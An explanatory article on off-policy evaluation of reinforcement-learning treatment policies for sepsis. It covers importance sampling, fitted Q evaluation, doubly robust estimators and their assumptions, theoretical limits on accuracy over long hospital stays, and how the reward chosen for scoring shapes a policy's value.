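# Off-policy evaluation of treatment policies for critical care, and why it fails

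## Treatment policies learned from intensive care records, and how they are scored

Off-policy evaluation is a group of statistical methods for estimating how well one way of making decisions would do, using data from decisions made in another way. In critical care, researchers use it to score treatment policies that a computer has learned from old hospital records through reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose effects may show only later. A trained policy takes in a patient's condition and recommends a treatment, such as a volume of fluid or a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. At that stage nobody has treated a patient according to the policy, so its developers use records of the same kind to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed it.

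### The dosing problem in sepsis

Much of this work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes out of control. Pan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sepsis*, cite a model-based estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021. Antibiotics attack the infection, but blood vessels also widen and leak, and blood pressure falls. Doctors keep blood flowing to the organs mainly with intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, chiefly norepinephrine, which constrict the vessels. *Sepsis Definitions* defines septic shock as sepsis in which, despite adequate fluid, the patient needs vasopressors to hold mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg and has a blood level of lactate (a sign of poorly supplied tissue) that stays above 2 mmol/L.

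Both fluids and vasopressors do harm in excess. Excess fluid collects in the lungs and other tissues. Vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm and severely reduce blood flow to the limbs and gut, as *Five things the intensivist cannot forget in the management of septic shock* warns.

How much fluid and vasopressor to give in sepsis is not settled. International guidelines from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, and vasopressors if blood pressure then stays low. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low for the first suggestion and very low for the second. For patients whose circulation is still poor after that much fluid, they accept either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy. Large trials have not shown either approach to be better. *Fluids in sepsis* summarises the CLASSIC trial of 1,554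 patients, in which 42.3% of those on restricted fluid died within 90 days, against 42.1% of those on standard care. Morgenstern (2026), in *ARISE FLUIDS*, reviews a newer trial that compared early vasopressors with more fluid in 1,000 patients; the median patient in either group spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Despite these similar averages, some patients may do better on fluid and others on vasopressors, in which case a policy that matched treatment to patient would be useful.

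A doctor gives some fluid, watches the response and decides again, and each dose changes the patient's condition before the next decision. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out two further difficulties. Death may come days after the decisions that contributed to it, and shorter-term goals, such as a particular blood pressure, may not correlate well with survival.

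### What the records hold

Most learned sepsis policies come from MIMIC, a series of free databases from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) covers more than 40,000 critical care patients between 2001 and 2012, with roughly one reading of each vital sign per hour. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 2008 to 2022 and includes 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people. It contains each patient's infusions, staff's bedside observations, laboratory results, and the date of death if the patient died within a year of leaving hospital.

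Staff made these records to look after patients, and the curators deliberately did not clean them, so implausible values remain. The records contain only the measurements that staff thought worth taking and the doses they judged patients needed. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) lists other databases that provide more records, including eICU, which has 200,859 stays across 208 American hospitals.

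### From a hospital stay to a decision process

Reinforcement learning requires each stay to be divided into a sequence of steps. Each step has a state (the patient data available to the algorithm), an action (the treatment) and a reward (a score). Gottesman and colleagues divided the stays of 19,275 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis into four-hour steps and used 47 features, including demographics, vital signs and laboratory results.

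The four-hour step is a convention. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) made it popular with a policy known as the AI Clinician. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists thirteen sepsis studies, eleven of which used it. In septic shock, a doctor can give a litre of fluid, see no response and start norepinephrine within one step, but the data keep only the total volume and the highest dose. Sun and Tang cite earlier work in which changing to one-hour steps significantly altered the learned policy.

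For the actions, researchers sort each of the two treatments into five levels, with level 0 meaning none. Gottesman and colleagues divided the remaining doses into quartiles of what physicians had prescribed. Sun and Tang use fixed clinical boundaries, which for a four-hour step come to:

| Level | Intravenous fluid in four hours | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
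| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

At each step, the policy chooses one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, which makes 25 possible combinations. It does not control antibiotics or any other care, though these also affect who survives. Because the choices multiply with each step, a stay of 20 steps allows 25<sup>20</sup> possible treatment courses, about 10<sup>28</sup>, and a database of some tens of thousands of patients contains almost none of them.

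The state should include everything about the patient that is relevant to what happens next. Sun and Tang treat the patient's true condition as hidden and train a neural network to infer a compact summary of it from past measurements and treatments. Simpler methods exist, and the choice of method can change the learned policy a good deal. In one experiment, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' current measurements into 100 clusters, used the cluster as the state, and learned a policy. They then repeated the process with the same data and algorithm, starting the clustering from four other random points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

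The reward turns the outcome into a number. A common design gives zero at every step except the last, where the reward is positive if the patient survived and negative or zero if not. Other designs add or subtract points along the way as the patient's condition changes. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps from now by γ<sup>*k*</sup>. As *ABC'S of AI* explains for clinicians, a factor close to 1 favours long-term results such as survival, and a factor close to 0 favours quick physiological improvement.

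### Policies, returns and values

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) of choosing treatment *a* for a patient in state *s*. Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning that they always choose the same treatment in a given state. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the records, and it describes how the clinicians tended to treat patients in each state. Nobody wrote it down, so researchers have to estimate it from what the clinicians did. The policy being tested is called the evaluated policy.

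One patient's sequence of states, treatments and rewards is a trajectory, τ. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it, and the value of a policy is the return to expect, on average, if that policy chose every treatment:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{k} r_k\right]$$

Here *r<sub>k</sub>* is the reward at step *k* and *T* is the number of steps in the stay. The subscript τ ∼ π means that the average is over trajectories that would occur under π. This is a problem because the records hold trajectories that occurred under the clinicians' decisions.

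Gottesman and colleagues use a rough calculation to show what a policy's value means. They score survival as +100 and death as −100, discount by 0.95 per step, and use an average stay of 13 steps. Of their patients, 21% died, so the average final score is 79 − 21 = 58. Discounting over 13 steps multiplies this by about 0.51, which gives the clinicians a value of about 30. If every patient survived, the value would be about 50, and a policy could exceed that only by also shortening stays. Sun and Tang score survival as +100 and death as 0, and do not discount when they evaluate policies. On their scale, a value is the percentage of patients who survive, so clinicians with the same 21% mortality would score 79.

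### Learning without trying anything

In a game or a simulator, a reinforcement learning algorithm improves by acting, seeing what follows and adjusting. In medicine, it has to learn from a fixed set of past experience instead. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) and the wider literature call this offline or batch reinforcement learning. The characteristic danger of this method is that the algorithm can assign a high value to a treatment that no clinician in the data gave, and no recorded outcome will correct that estimate.

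Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, those with high scores on SOFA, a clinical measure of organ failure. In the records, nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There were no comparable untreated patients, so the algorithm rated the option that clinicians had rarely or never tried above those with known bad results. In another experiment, the algorithm could decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options.

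Errors of that kind are the clearest reason not to try a learned policy on patients straight away. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the policy close to what clinicians did, but a policy that only imitates clinicians cannot improve on them. The newest work still faces this trade-off. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a sepsis policy built on a language model and designed so that off-policy evaluation could score it. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, which applies the same methods to a different drug, notes that confidence in an evaluation is low when the learned policy departs substantially from current practice.

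A randomised trial would avoid these difficulties, but trials are slow, and an ethics committee will want some reason to think the policy is at least as good as current care. So a favourable estimate from records usually comes first, and the trial may not confirm it. In the OVISS study of 2025, which *ABC'S of AI* discusses, researchers used reinforcement learning on more than 14,000 patients to find the best moment to start vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor. They projected that mortality would have been lower if doctors had followed the model (odds ratio 0.81). In November 2026, *Septischer Schock* in Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. That trial compared earlier with later starts, so it does not by itself refute a rule that picks the moment for each patient, but it gives reason to doubt the projection.

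### What off-policy evaluation has to answer

If researchers could treat many patients by the new policy, they would average the returns. Instead they have to estimate what would have happened under treatments that the patients in the records did not receive.

Suppose a patient got a litre of fluid in the first four hours and no vasopressor, and the learned policy would have started norepinephrine. The records show the patient's condition at the eighth hour after fluid alone, but not what it would have been on norepinephrine, which the policy's next recommendation depends on. After one such disagreement, the rest of the recorded stay might not have happened under the policy. The estimate therefore has to rely on assumptions, whether it comes from sufficiently similar patients who were treated as the policy would have treated them or from a model of how patients respond.

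Studies of learned treatment policies usually report their results as a table of scores. *Smart Imitator*, a 2025 paper on learning from imperfect clinical decisions, has one for sepsis, in which the clinicians have an estimated value of 9.40 and the best learned policy 20.40. A policy trained with D3QN, a standard deep learning method, has a much lower value than the clinicians, at 3.47, but also a lower estimated mortality, at 14.76% against their 21.36%. Either at least one of these estimates is wrong, or the reward measures something other than survival. Resolving this requires asking separately whether an estimate is accurate, whether it ranks policies correctly, and whether the reward measures what matters to patients.

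An estimate of a policy's value is accurate if it is close to the value the policy would have if doctors used it. There is good reason to doubt that records alone can provide an accurate estimate. The meta-analysis *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis* found a larger mortality benefit from restricting fluid in observational studies than in randomised trials, and that comparison was much simpler than one between two 20-step policies.

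An estimator with large errors can still rank policies correctly, and one with small errors can rank them wrongly. Suppose 80% of patients would survive under one policy and 82% under another. Estimates of 90% and 92% are each ten points too high but put the policies in the right order, while estimates of 82% and 81% are within two points of the true values but reverse the order. The correct order may be enough for a hospital choosing between policies, but a claim that a policy would save a given number of lives also requires accurate survival estimates.

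Neither property helps if the reward is wrong. The same meta-analysis associated restricted fluid with less kidney injury and less time on a ventilator, but its main analysis of randomised trials found no reduction in overall mortality. A reward built on organ function would therefore favour restriction, while one that counted only survival would give it little or no advantage. Even with an error-free estimator, someone would still have to decide which reward reflects what patients care about.

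## How the standard estimators work and what they assume

Importance sampling changes how much each patient's recorded outcome counts. The direct method uses the records to model how patients respond to treatment, then predicts what would happen under the new policy. Doubly robust estimators combine the two.

### Importance sampling

Write π<sub>b</sub> for the clinicians' behaviour policy and π<sub>e</sub> for the evaluated policy. Under either policy π, the probability of a particular trajectory is

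$$P_{\pi}(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_k \mid s_k)\; p(r_k, s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)$$

The first factor is the chance that a patient arrives in state *s*<sub>0</sub>. Within the product, π gives the chance of each treatment, and the last factor gives the chance of each response to it. Nobody knows this last factor, since it would take a complete model of how septic patients react to fluids and vasopressors. But it describes the patient and not the doctor, so it is the same under both policies. It therefore cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

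$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{P_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \prod_{k=0}^{T-1}\rho_k, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{\pi_e(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

Only the treatment probabilities remain. The importance sampling (IS) estimate multiplies each patient's return *G<sub>i</sub>* by this weight and averages over the *n* patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i$$

For a single decision, if clinicians start norepinephrine in 25 of 100 similar patients and the policy would start it half the time, each of the 25 gets a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2, and each of the other 75 gets 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. Each group then counts as 50 patients, as it would under the policy.

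The estimate is unbiased, which means its errors would average to zero over many data sets of the same size. But researchers have only one data set, and the estimate from it can be far off.

### Per-decision and weighted versions

A treatment at hour 40 cannot change a reward at hour 12, so there is no reason to multiply the earlier reward by the later ratio. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, written ρ<sub>0:k</sub>:

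$$\hat V_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{k}\,\rho^{(i)}_{0:k}\, r^{(i)}_k$$

Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward by only the ratios up to that point in the stay. The later ratios average 1, so leaving them out keeps the estimate unbiased and usually reduces its variance. But if the only reward is for survival at the end of the stay, that reward is weighted by the full product of ratios, and the formula reduces to ordinary importance sampling.

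Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights should average 1, but in any one sample they may average 0.7 or 1.3, and ordinary importance sampling carries that error into its estimate. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) removes this error, and its estimate is a weighted average of returns that patients actually had, so it can't imply an impossible survival rate such as 114%. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes the version that combines this weighting with per-decision ratios as the most practical of the importance sampling estimators.

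Weighted importance sampling is biased, and with few data it tends to make a new policy look more like current practice than it is. With one patient, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's own return, which reflects how the clinicians performed. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that as patients are added, the expected value of the estimate moves from the behaviour policy's value towards the evaluated policy's.

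### How many patients carry the estimate

For a deterministic policy, π<sub>e</sub> is 1 for the recommended treatment and 0 for the rest. A single disagreement between clinician and policy makes the whole product zero, so the patient's outcome doesn't count toward the estimate.

If 1,000 patients each have stays of 13 steps, and at every step the clinician has a 0.7 chance of giving the treatment the policy recommends, the chance of agreement throughout is 0.7<sup>13</sup>, just under 1%. About 10 of the 1,000 patients therefore have a nonzero weight, and each of those weights is 1/0.7<sup>13</sup>, or about 103. The last column below instead shows a trajectory in which every ratio is 3, because the policy gives 60% probability to treatments that clinicians chose 20% of the time.

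| Steps | Matching patients in 1,000 | Weight of each match | Weight if every ratio is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 5 | 168 | 5.9 | 243 |
| 10 | 28 | 35 | 59,049 |
| 13 | 10 | 103 | 1.6 million |
| 20 | under 1 | 1,253 | 3.5 billion |

Suppose that 80% of patients would survive under the policy, with survival scored as 100 and death as 0. If 13 patients happen to match the policy and 11 of them survived, ordinary importance sampling gives 11 × 103 × 100/1,000, or about 114. If 7 match and 5 of them survived, it gives 52. WIS gives 85 and 71 for the same samples. The standard error is about 29 points for the ordinary estimate and 13 for the weighted one. If doctors had treated all 1,000 patients by the policy, the standard error would have been 1.3 points.

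The effective sample size (ESS) is meant to warn readers about this, but it has more than one definition. Gottesman and colleagues count the patients whose weight is not zero, which gives 10 here. Another common formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, also takes account of how unequal the weights are:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With ten equal weights, Kish's formula also gives 10. But suppose one of the ten patients received, at a single step, a treatment that clinicians choose for such patients only 5% of the time. That patient's weight rises from 103 to about 1,445, which is 61% of the total. The count of non-zero weights is still 10, but Kish's formula now gives 2.6. Two papers that report an ESS of 10 may therefore have quite different amounts of evidence.

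Policies that choose treatments at random avoid the zeros, but their weights still vary more as the stay gets longer. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) explains why. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of one term per step, so over a long stay it is roughly normally distributed, and the variance of the weight is about *e<sup>Tv</sup>* − 1, where *T* is the number of steps and *v* is the variance of the log ratio at one step. If *v* is 0.5, the average weight over 1,000 patients, which should be 1, has a standard error of about 0.8 at 13 steps and 4.7 at 20. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this exponential growth the "curse of horizon" and notes that WIS often reduces the variance but in general does not eliminate the exponential growth.

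### The direct method

The direct method avoids products of ratios altogether. It uses a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return if a patient in state *s* receives treatment *a* now and the evaluated policy makes every later choice. Averaging *Q* over the policy's own choices gives the value of the state, *V*(*s*). The two are linked by the Bellman equation, which says that the return from now on is the present reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

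$$Q(s_k,a_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})\mid s_k,a_k\right], \qquad V(s)=\sum_a \pi_e(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

A model-based estimate starts with a model of the patient dynamics. If the states are clusters, the researcher can fit this model by counting how often patients who received a given treatment in one cluster then moved to each other cluster or died. The researcher then applies the Bellman equation backwards from the end of the stay.

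Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) skips the model of the dynamics and learns *Q* by regression. It begins at the last step, where it predicts the final reward from the state and treatment. One step earlier, the quantity to predict is the recorded reward plus the value that the previous regression assigns to the next state, assuming the policy chooses the treatment there. The procedure repeats this back to the first step:

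$$\hat Q_k=\arg\min_f\sum_i\Big(f(s^{(i)}_k,a^{(i)}_k)-r^{(i)}_k-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s^{(i)}_{k+1})\,\hat Q_{k+1}(s^{(i)}_{k+1},a')\Big)^2$$

In both variants, the final estimate is the average predicted value of the states in which patients arrived:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\hat V(s^{(i)}_0)$$

FQE uses data from every patient, including those whose doctors chose different treatments from the policy, so its estimate varies much less from sample to sample. But the estimate is not guaranteed to be right on average. The regression needs a value for the treatment that the policy would give next, and if few similar patients received that treatment, the value is an extrapolation. Any error in this value carries over into the regression target for the previous step, and so on back to admission. Jiang and Li warn that this bias is generally hard to measure from the data.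 A narrow confidence interval around an FQE estimate mostly reflects sampling variation and is little evidence that the regression has the right form.

Thomas and Brunskill built two small artificial problems to show how a model-based estimator can fail or succeed. In one, the model could not represent the true dynamics, and its error levelled off above zero however much data they added. In the other, the model quickly converged on the true dynamics and gave more accurate estimates than the estimators that used importance weights.

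### The doubly robust estimator

A doubly robust (DR) estimator starts from the learned value and uses importance weights to correct it. Jiang and Li extended the idea from single decisions to sequences. For each patient, the calculation runs backwards from zero after the last step:

$$\hat V^{(k)}_{\text{DR}}=\hat V(s_k)+\rho_k\left(r_k+\gamma \hat V^{(k+1)}_{\text{DR}}-\hat Q(s_k,a_k)\right)$$

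The bracket compares what followed the treatment with what the model predicted. Writing the recursion out in full gives

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V(s_0)+\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\rho_{0:k}\left[r_k+\gamma\hat V(s_{k+1})-\hat Q(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

This form shows why one correct component is enough. If the value function is right, the square bracket averages zero for every state and treatment, so its product with the weights also averages zero, even if the weights are wrong. If instead the behaviour policy is right, the weights are right, and the average of ρ<sub>k</sub> times the predicted *Q* equals the predicted *V* of the same state, whatever the predictions are. The predicted terms then cancel in pairs on average, leaving the per-decision importance sampling estimate. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019)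 sets out both cancellations.

When both components are wrong, neither cancellation is complete. For a single decision, the average error works out as

$$\sum_a \pi_e(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right)\left(Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,a)\right)$$

where the hats mark estimates. The two errors multiply, which helps if both are small: a 10% error in each leaves about 1%. Kallus and Uehara show that it is enough for each error to shrink in proportion to *n*<sup>−1/4</sup>, slow enough for flexible machine learning methods, because the product then shrinks at the usual rate of *n*<sup>−1/2</sup>.

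But large errors in the model and the estimated treatment probabilities multiply too. Suppose the policy always gives a treatment under which 70% of patients survive, the model predicts 80%, and clinicians give the treatment half the time. If the researcher estimates the clinicians' probability correctly, as 0.5, the DR estimate averages 70%. If the researcher estimates it as 0.25, the correction is twice as large as it should be and the estimate averages 60%, no closer to the truth than the model's prediction. At 0.1, it averages 30%. Over many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios between the policy's probability of each treatment and the clinicians' estimated probability, so even small errors in the estimated probabilities can build up to this size.

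Variance is also a problem. Patients in the same state respond differently to the same treatment, so the bracket is rarely zero for an individual even when the model is perfect, and a large weight magnifies the difference. Thomas and Brunskill say this is why a DR estimate can do worse than the model it uses. They propose a weighted version, which divides the weights at each step by their sum, and a blend called MAGIC, which can use importance weights for the early part of a trajectory and the model for the rest. On their artificial problems, MAGIC generally came close to the better of the two methods it combines or beat both.

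### What happens when clinician and policy disagree

With a deterministic policy, ρ<sub>k</sub> is zero at the first step where the clinician's treatment differs from the policy's. The bracket then drops out, and the estimate for the rest of the stay is the model's prediction for the patient's state at that step. If the treatments differ at the first step of the stay, the patient contributes only the prediction made at admission. In the 13-step example, this happens to 30% of patients, and treatment differs from the policy's at some point for 99%. If survival is the only reward, the outcomes of those 99% do not enter the correction and affect the estimate only through whatever the model learned from them.

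Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, with one of the first deep learning policies for sepsis. They used the MIMIC-III records of 17,898 patients, four fifths to train a neural network and the rest to test it. The reward at the end of each stay was +15 for survival and −15 for death. Smaller rewards between steps depended on changes in the SOFA score of organ failure and in blood lactate. The policy always chose the treatment with the highest predicted value.

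Their initial DR estimates put the policy above the clinicians. But they acknowledge in an appendix that, because the policy is deterministic, the estimate often depends only on the learned model and is then no more accurate than that model. They also say they could not easily give statistical guarantees, so they relied on qualitative comparisons instead. Their caution was right, and it applies to any DR estimate for a deterministic policy that often departs from clinical practice. Such an estimate may make little use of importance weights, even if a results table labels it "doubly robust".

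### What has to be true

Every estimator here relies on support, which means that wherever the evaluated policy might give a treatment, clinicians must sometimes have given it to patients in the same state. Without support, the estimators still produce a number and no error message, but they fail in different ways. Suppose a policy would give 20% of patients a treatment that no clinician gave to anyone in their state. Ordinary importance sampling leaves out these patients' returns, which amounts to assuming that they all die if death scores 0, or that half of them die if death scores −100 and survival +100. WIS in effect assumes that they do as well as everyone else. FQE extrapolates from other treatments or other patients, and DR inherits that extrapolation.

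The second assumption, called sequential ignorability, is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that nothing missing from the state influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The patient's response cancelled in the derivation of the weights only because of this assumption. If doctors gave norepinephrine to patients who looked worse in some way that nobody recorded, the recorded responses come from sicker patients and don't show how the policy's patients would respond. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no calculation on the data can confirm the assumption, so it has to be argued from clinical knowledge.

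The state must also contain enough information, and how much is enough depends on the method. Importance sampling over whole trajectories can work with an incomplete picture of the patient, as long as the researcher knows the probability of each treatment given everything the clinicians took into account. FQE and clustered models need a fuller state, one that predicts what comes next so well that the earlier history adds nothing. A state that records the current blood pressure but not how much fluid the patient has already received probably does not meet this requirement.

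Importance sampling needs a correct behaviour policy, the direct method needs a correct value function or model, and DR needs only one of the two to be correct. DR therefore protects against choosing the wrong form for one of the two regressions, but not against a confounder missing from the records. Researchers usually estimate both regressions from the same state variables, so a missing confounder makes both wrong.

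Jiang and Li note that importance sampling and DR stay unbiased only if the evaluated policy does not depend on the records used to score it. Otherwise the policy may score well because it was fitted to chance outcomes in those records. They also fit the value function on records not used for scoring, or they split the records into parts, score each part with a value function fitted on the others, and average the results.

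### Why critical care is a hard case

Gottesman and colleagues argue that these estimators are unreliable for sepsis because the outcome appears only at the end and learned policies are usually deterministic. When survival is the only reward, importance sampling needs patients whose entire course of treatment matches the policy. In diabetes, a reward for keeping glucose in range could arrive at every step, so a patient who followed the policy for only three steps would still provide some evidence about it.

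Stays are also long. With 25 treatments to choose from at each step, the 0.7 agreement in the example may well be too high. At 0.5, one 13-step stay in 8,192 would match, leaving two or three patients in a cohort the size of the one Gottesman and colleagues used. In their test set, 25 of 3,855 patients had non-zero weight. At 0.7 agreement, 24% of four-step stays match, but only 1% of 13-step stays do. The patients who remain are therefore mostly those who left intensive care early or died early, and the few with long stays have very large weights.

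Jiang and Li assume that the behaviour policy is known, as do Thomas and Brunskill. That is reasonable for a website that picks advertisements at random with set probabilities, but researchers can only estimate clinicians' probabilities of choosing each treatment, and the errors compound over successive steps. If every estimate is 10% too low, a 13-step weight comes out 3.9 times too large. WIS cancels an error that is the same for all patients, but not one that varies between patients, as it would if rare treatments were harder to predict.

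Evaluation is easier for a policy that stays closer to practice. In the example, suppose a blended policy follows the recommendation half the time and the clinicians' usual pattern the other half at each step. A matching step now has a ratio of 1.21 and a mismatched step has a ratio of 0.5, so no patient is excluded, and Kish's effective sample size rises from about 10 to about 266. But this estimates the outcomes of the blended policy, not what would happen if doctors followed the recommendation every time.

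### Limits that no estimator can beat

These difficulties might only mean that the estimators are poor and that someone will find a better one. Theory partly rules this out. Jiang and Li considered a patient whose state is the entire history so far, with a single reward at the end and no discounting, which is close to the sepsis problem with a survival reward. They proved that, per trajectory, the variance of any unbiased estimator is at least

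$$\sum_{k=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\rho_{0:k-1}^{2}\,\operatorname{Var}_k\left(V(s_k)\right)\right]$$

Here Var<sub>k</sub> measures the uncertainty in the patient's prospects at step *k*, given everything before it, and *V*(*s<sub>T</sub>*) is the final outcome. The squared weights appear in the bound itself, so they are not a defect of one formula. A DR estimator with a perfect value function reaches the bound exactly.

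In the running example, suppose that 80% of patients survive under the policy and that the uncertainty about survival resolves evenly over the 13 steps. Even if the value function and the clinicians' probabilities are both known exactly, the smallest possible standard error with 1,000 patients is about 6 percentage points. With 20 steps, it is about 18. Such an estimate would give little guidance for a trial designed to detect a two-point difference in mortality.

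An estimator can have lower variance if it is biased or assumes more about the problem. One such assumption is the Markov property, which holds that the history is irrelevant once the current state is known. Kallus and Uehara showed that without this assumption, the best achievable squared error in large samples generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. With it, that error grows no faster than the square of the number of steps, times a constant that depends on how differently the two policies distribute patients over states and treatments.

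### Weighting states instead of whole stays

The way to exploit the Markov property is to stop asking how likely a whole trajectory is, and to ask only how often each policy brings patients to a given state. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with states arranged in a circle. The behaviour policy usually moves clockwise and the evaluated policy usually moves anticlockwise. If "usually" means 90% of the time, each step has a ratio of 9 or 1/9, and products of these soon become useless. Yet in the long run both policies spend the same share of time in every state, so it is enough to weight each step by its own ratio. In general, their estimator weights a recorded reward by

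$$\frac{d_{\pi_e}(s)}{d_{\pi_b}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

where *d* is the share of time spent in a state. The first ratio is unknown and has to be learned, which introduces a new source of error. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds a learned value function, so that the estimate is accurate if either component is.

Hospital stays are finite, and Xie and colleagues adapted the idea to trajectories of fixed length by estimating the distribution of states at each step. They proved that the squared error grows at most in proportion to the cube of the number of steps. When the total return has a fixed limit, as it does with a single reward for survival, the error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) found further gains when the dynamics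 do not change over time, but its results are for trajectories whose length grows without limit, a poor match for a stay of 13 steps.

State weighting therefore avoids the exponential growth if different patients pass through the same states and those states are sufficient. In intensive care, these two requirements conflict. If the state is the patient's full history, no two patients share one, and the state ratio equals the product of step ratios it was meant to replace. Coarse clusters recur often but omit information that matters, while finer clusters require more patients. As a rough guide, one condition in the proof by Xie and colleagues requires about 15,000 patients for 100 equally common clusters and about 142,000 for 750, the number Gottesman and colleagues used when they evaluated policies. The method may work with fewer patients, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

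Regression can also need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assumed conditions that look ideal for FQE: the value function of every policy is exactly linear in *d* known features, and the data cover all the features well. For a single decision, ordinary regression would succeed with a modest sample under these conditions. For *T* steps, they constructed problems in which any method needs on the order of (*d*/2)<sup>*T*</sup> samples, which is about 1.2 billion with ten features and 13 steps. One of their constructions has rewards only at the last step. These are worst cases, and there is no evidence that sepsis is one of them. But they show that good features and broad data are not enough by themselves to guarantee an accurate estimate.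 Either the policy must also stay close to the one that produced the data, or the features must satisfy stronger conditions that are hard to check.

Intensive care may most closely match a problem in which the true state is hidden and the policy compensates by using the history of observations. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, proved that no "model-free" method can evaluate all such policies with an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the length of the stay. A model-free method, in their sense, looks up the policy's choices only for histories in the records. Importance sampling, FQE and state weighting all do this. A method that fits a full model of the hidden process can succeed, because it can simulate new histories and apply the policy to them. The proof that it can succeed requires the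 correct model to be among the candidates. It also requires either that the behaviour policy ignores the past or that each observation reveals a good deal about the hidden state. Doctors do not ignore the past, and one set of readings may reveal little about a septic patient's future course. Zhang and Jiang conjectured that evaluation is intractable when neither condition holds, but they had no proof either way.

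## Why a policy's value depends on the reward used to score it

A policy's value is an expected sum of rewards, so it depends on the reward *R* that researchers choose. Changing *R* changes the quantity being estimated, and more data or a better estimator will not change that. At the same mortality, clinicians had a value of about 30 on one of the scales described earlier and 79 on another. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared sepsis policies under several rewards, and the clinicians in its test set had a value of −4.39 under one of those rewards. The cohorts differ somewhat, but most of the gap between these values comes from the scoring.

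### Three rewards used for sepsis

The simplest reward depends only on survival:

$$R_{\text{surv}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{before the last step}\\ +100 & \text{at the last step, if the patient survives}\\ -100 & \text{at the last step, if the patient dies}\end{cases}$$

Even a reward based on survival depends on how survival is defined. Komorowski and colleagues based theirs on death within 90 days, while Luo and colleagues changed this to death in hospital, to tie the outcome more closely to the treatment. A patient who dies six weeks after going home scores −100 under the first definition and +100 under the second.

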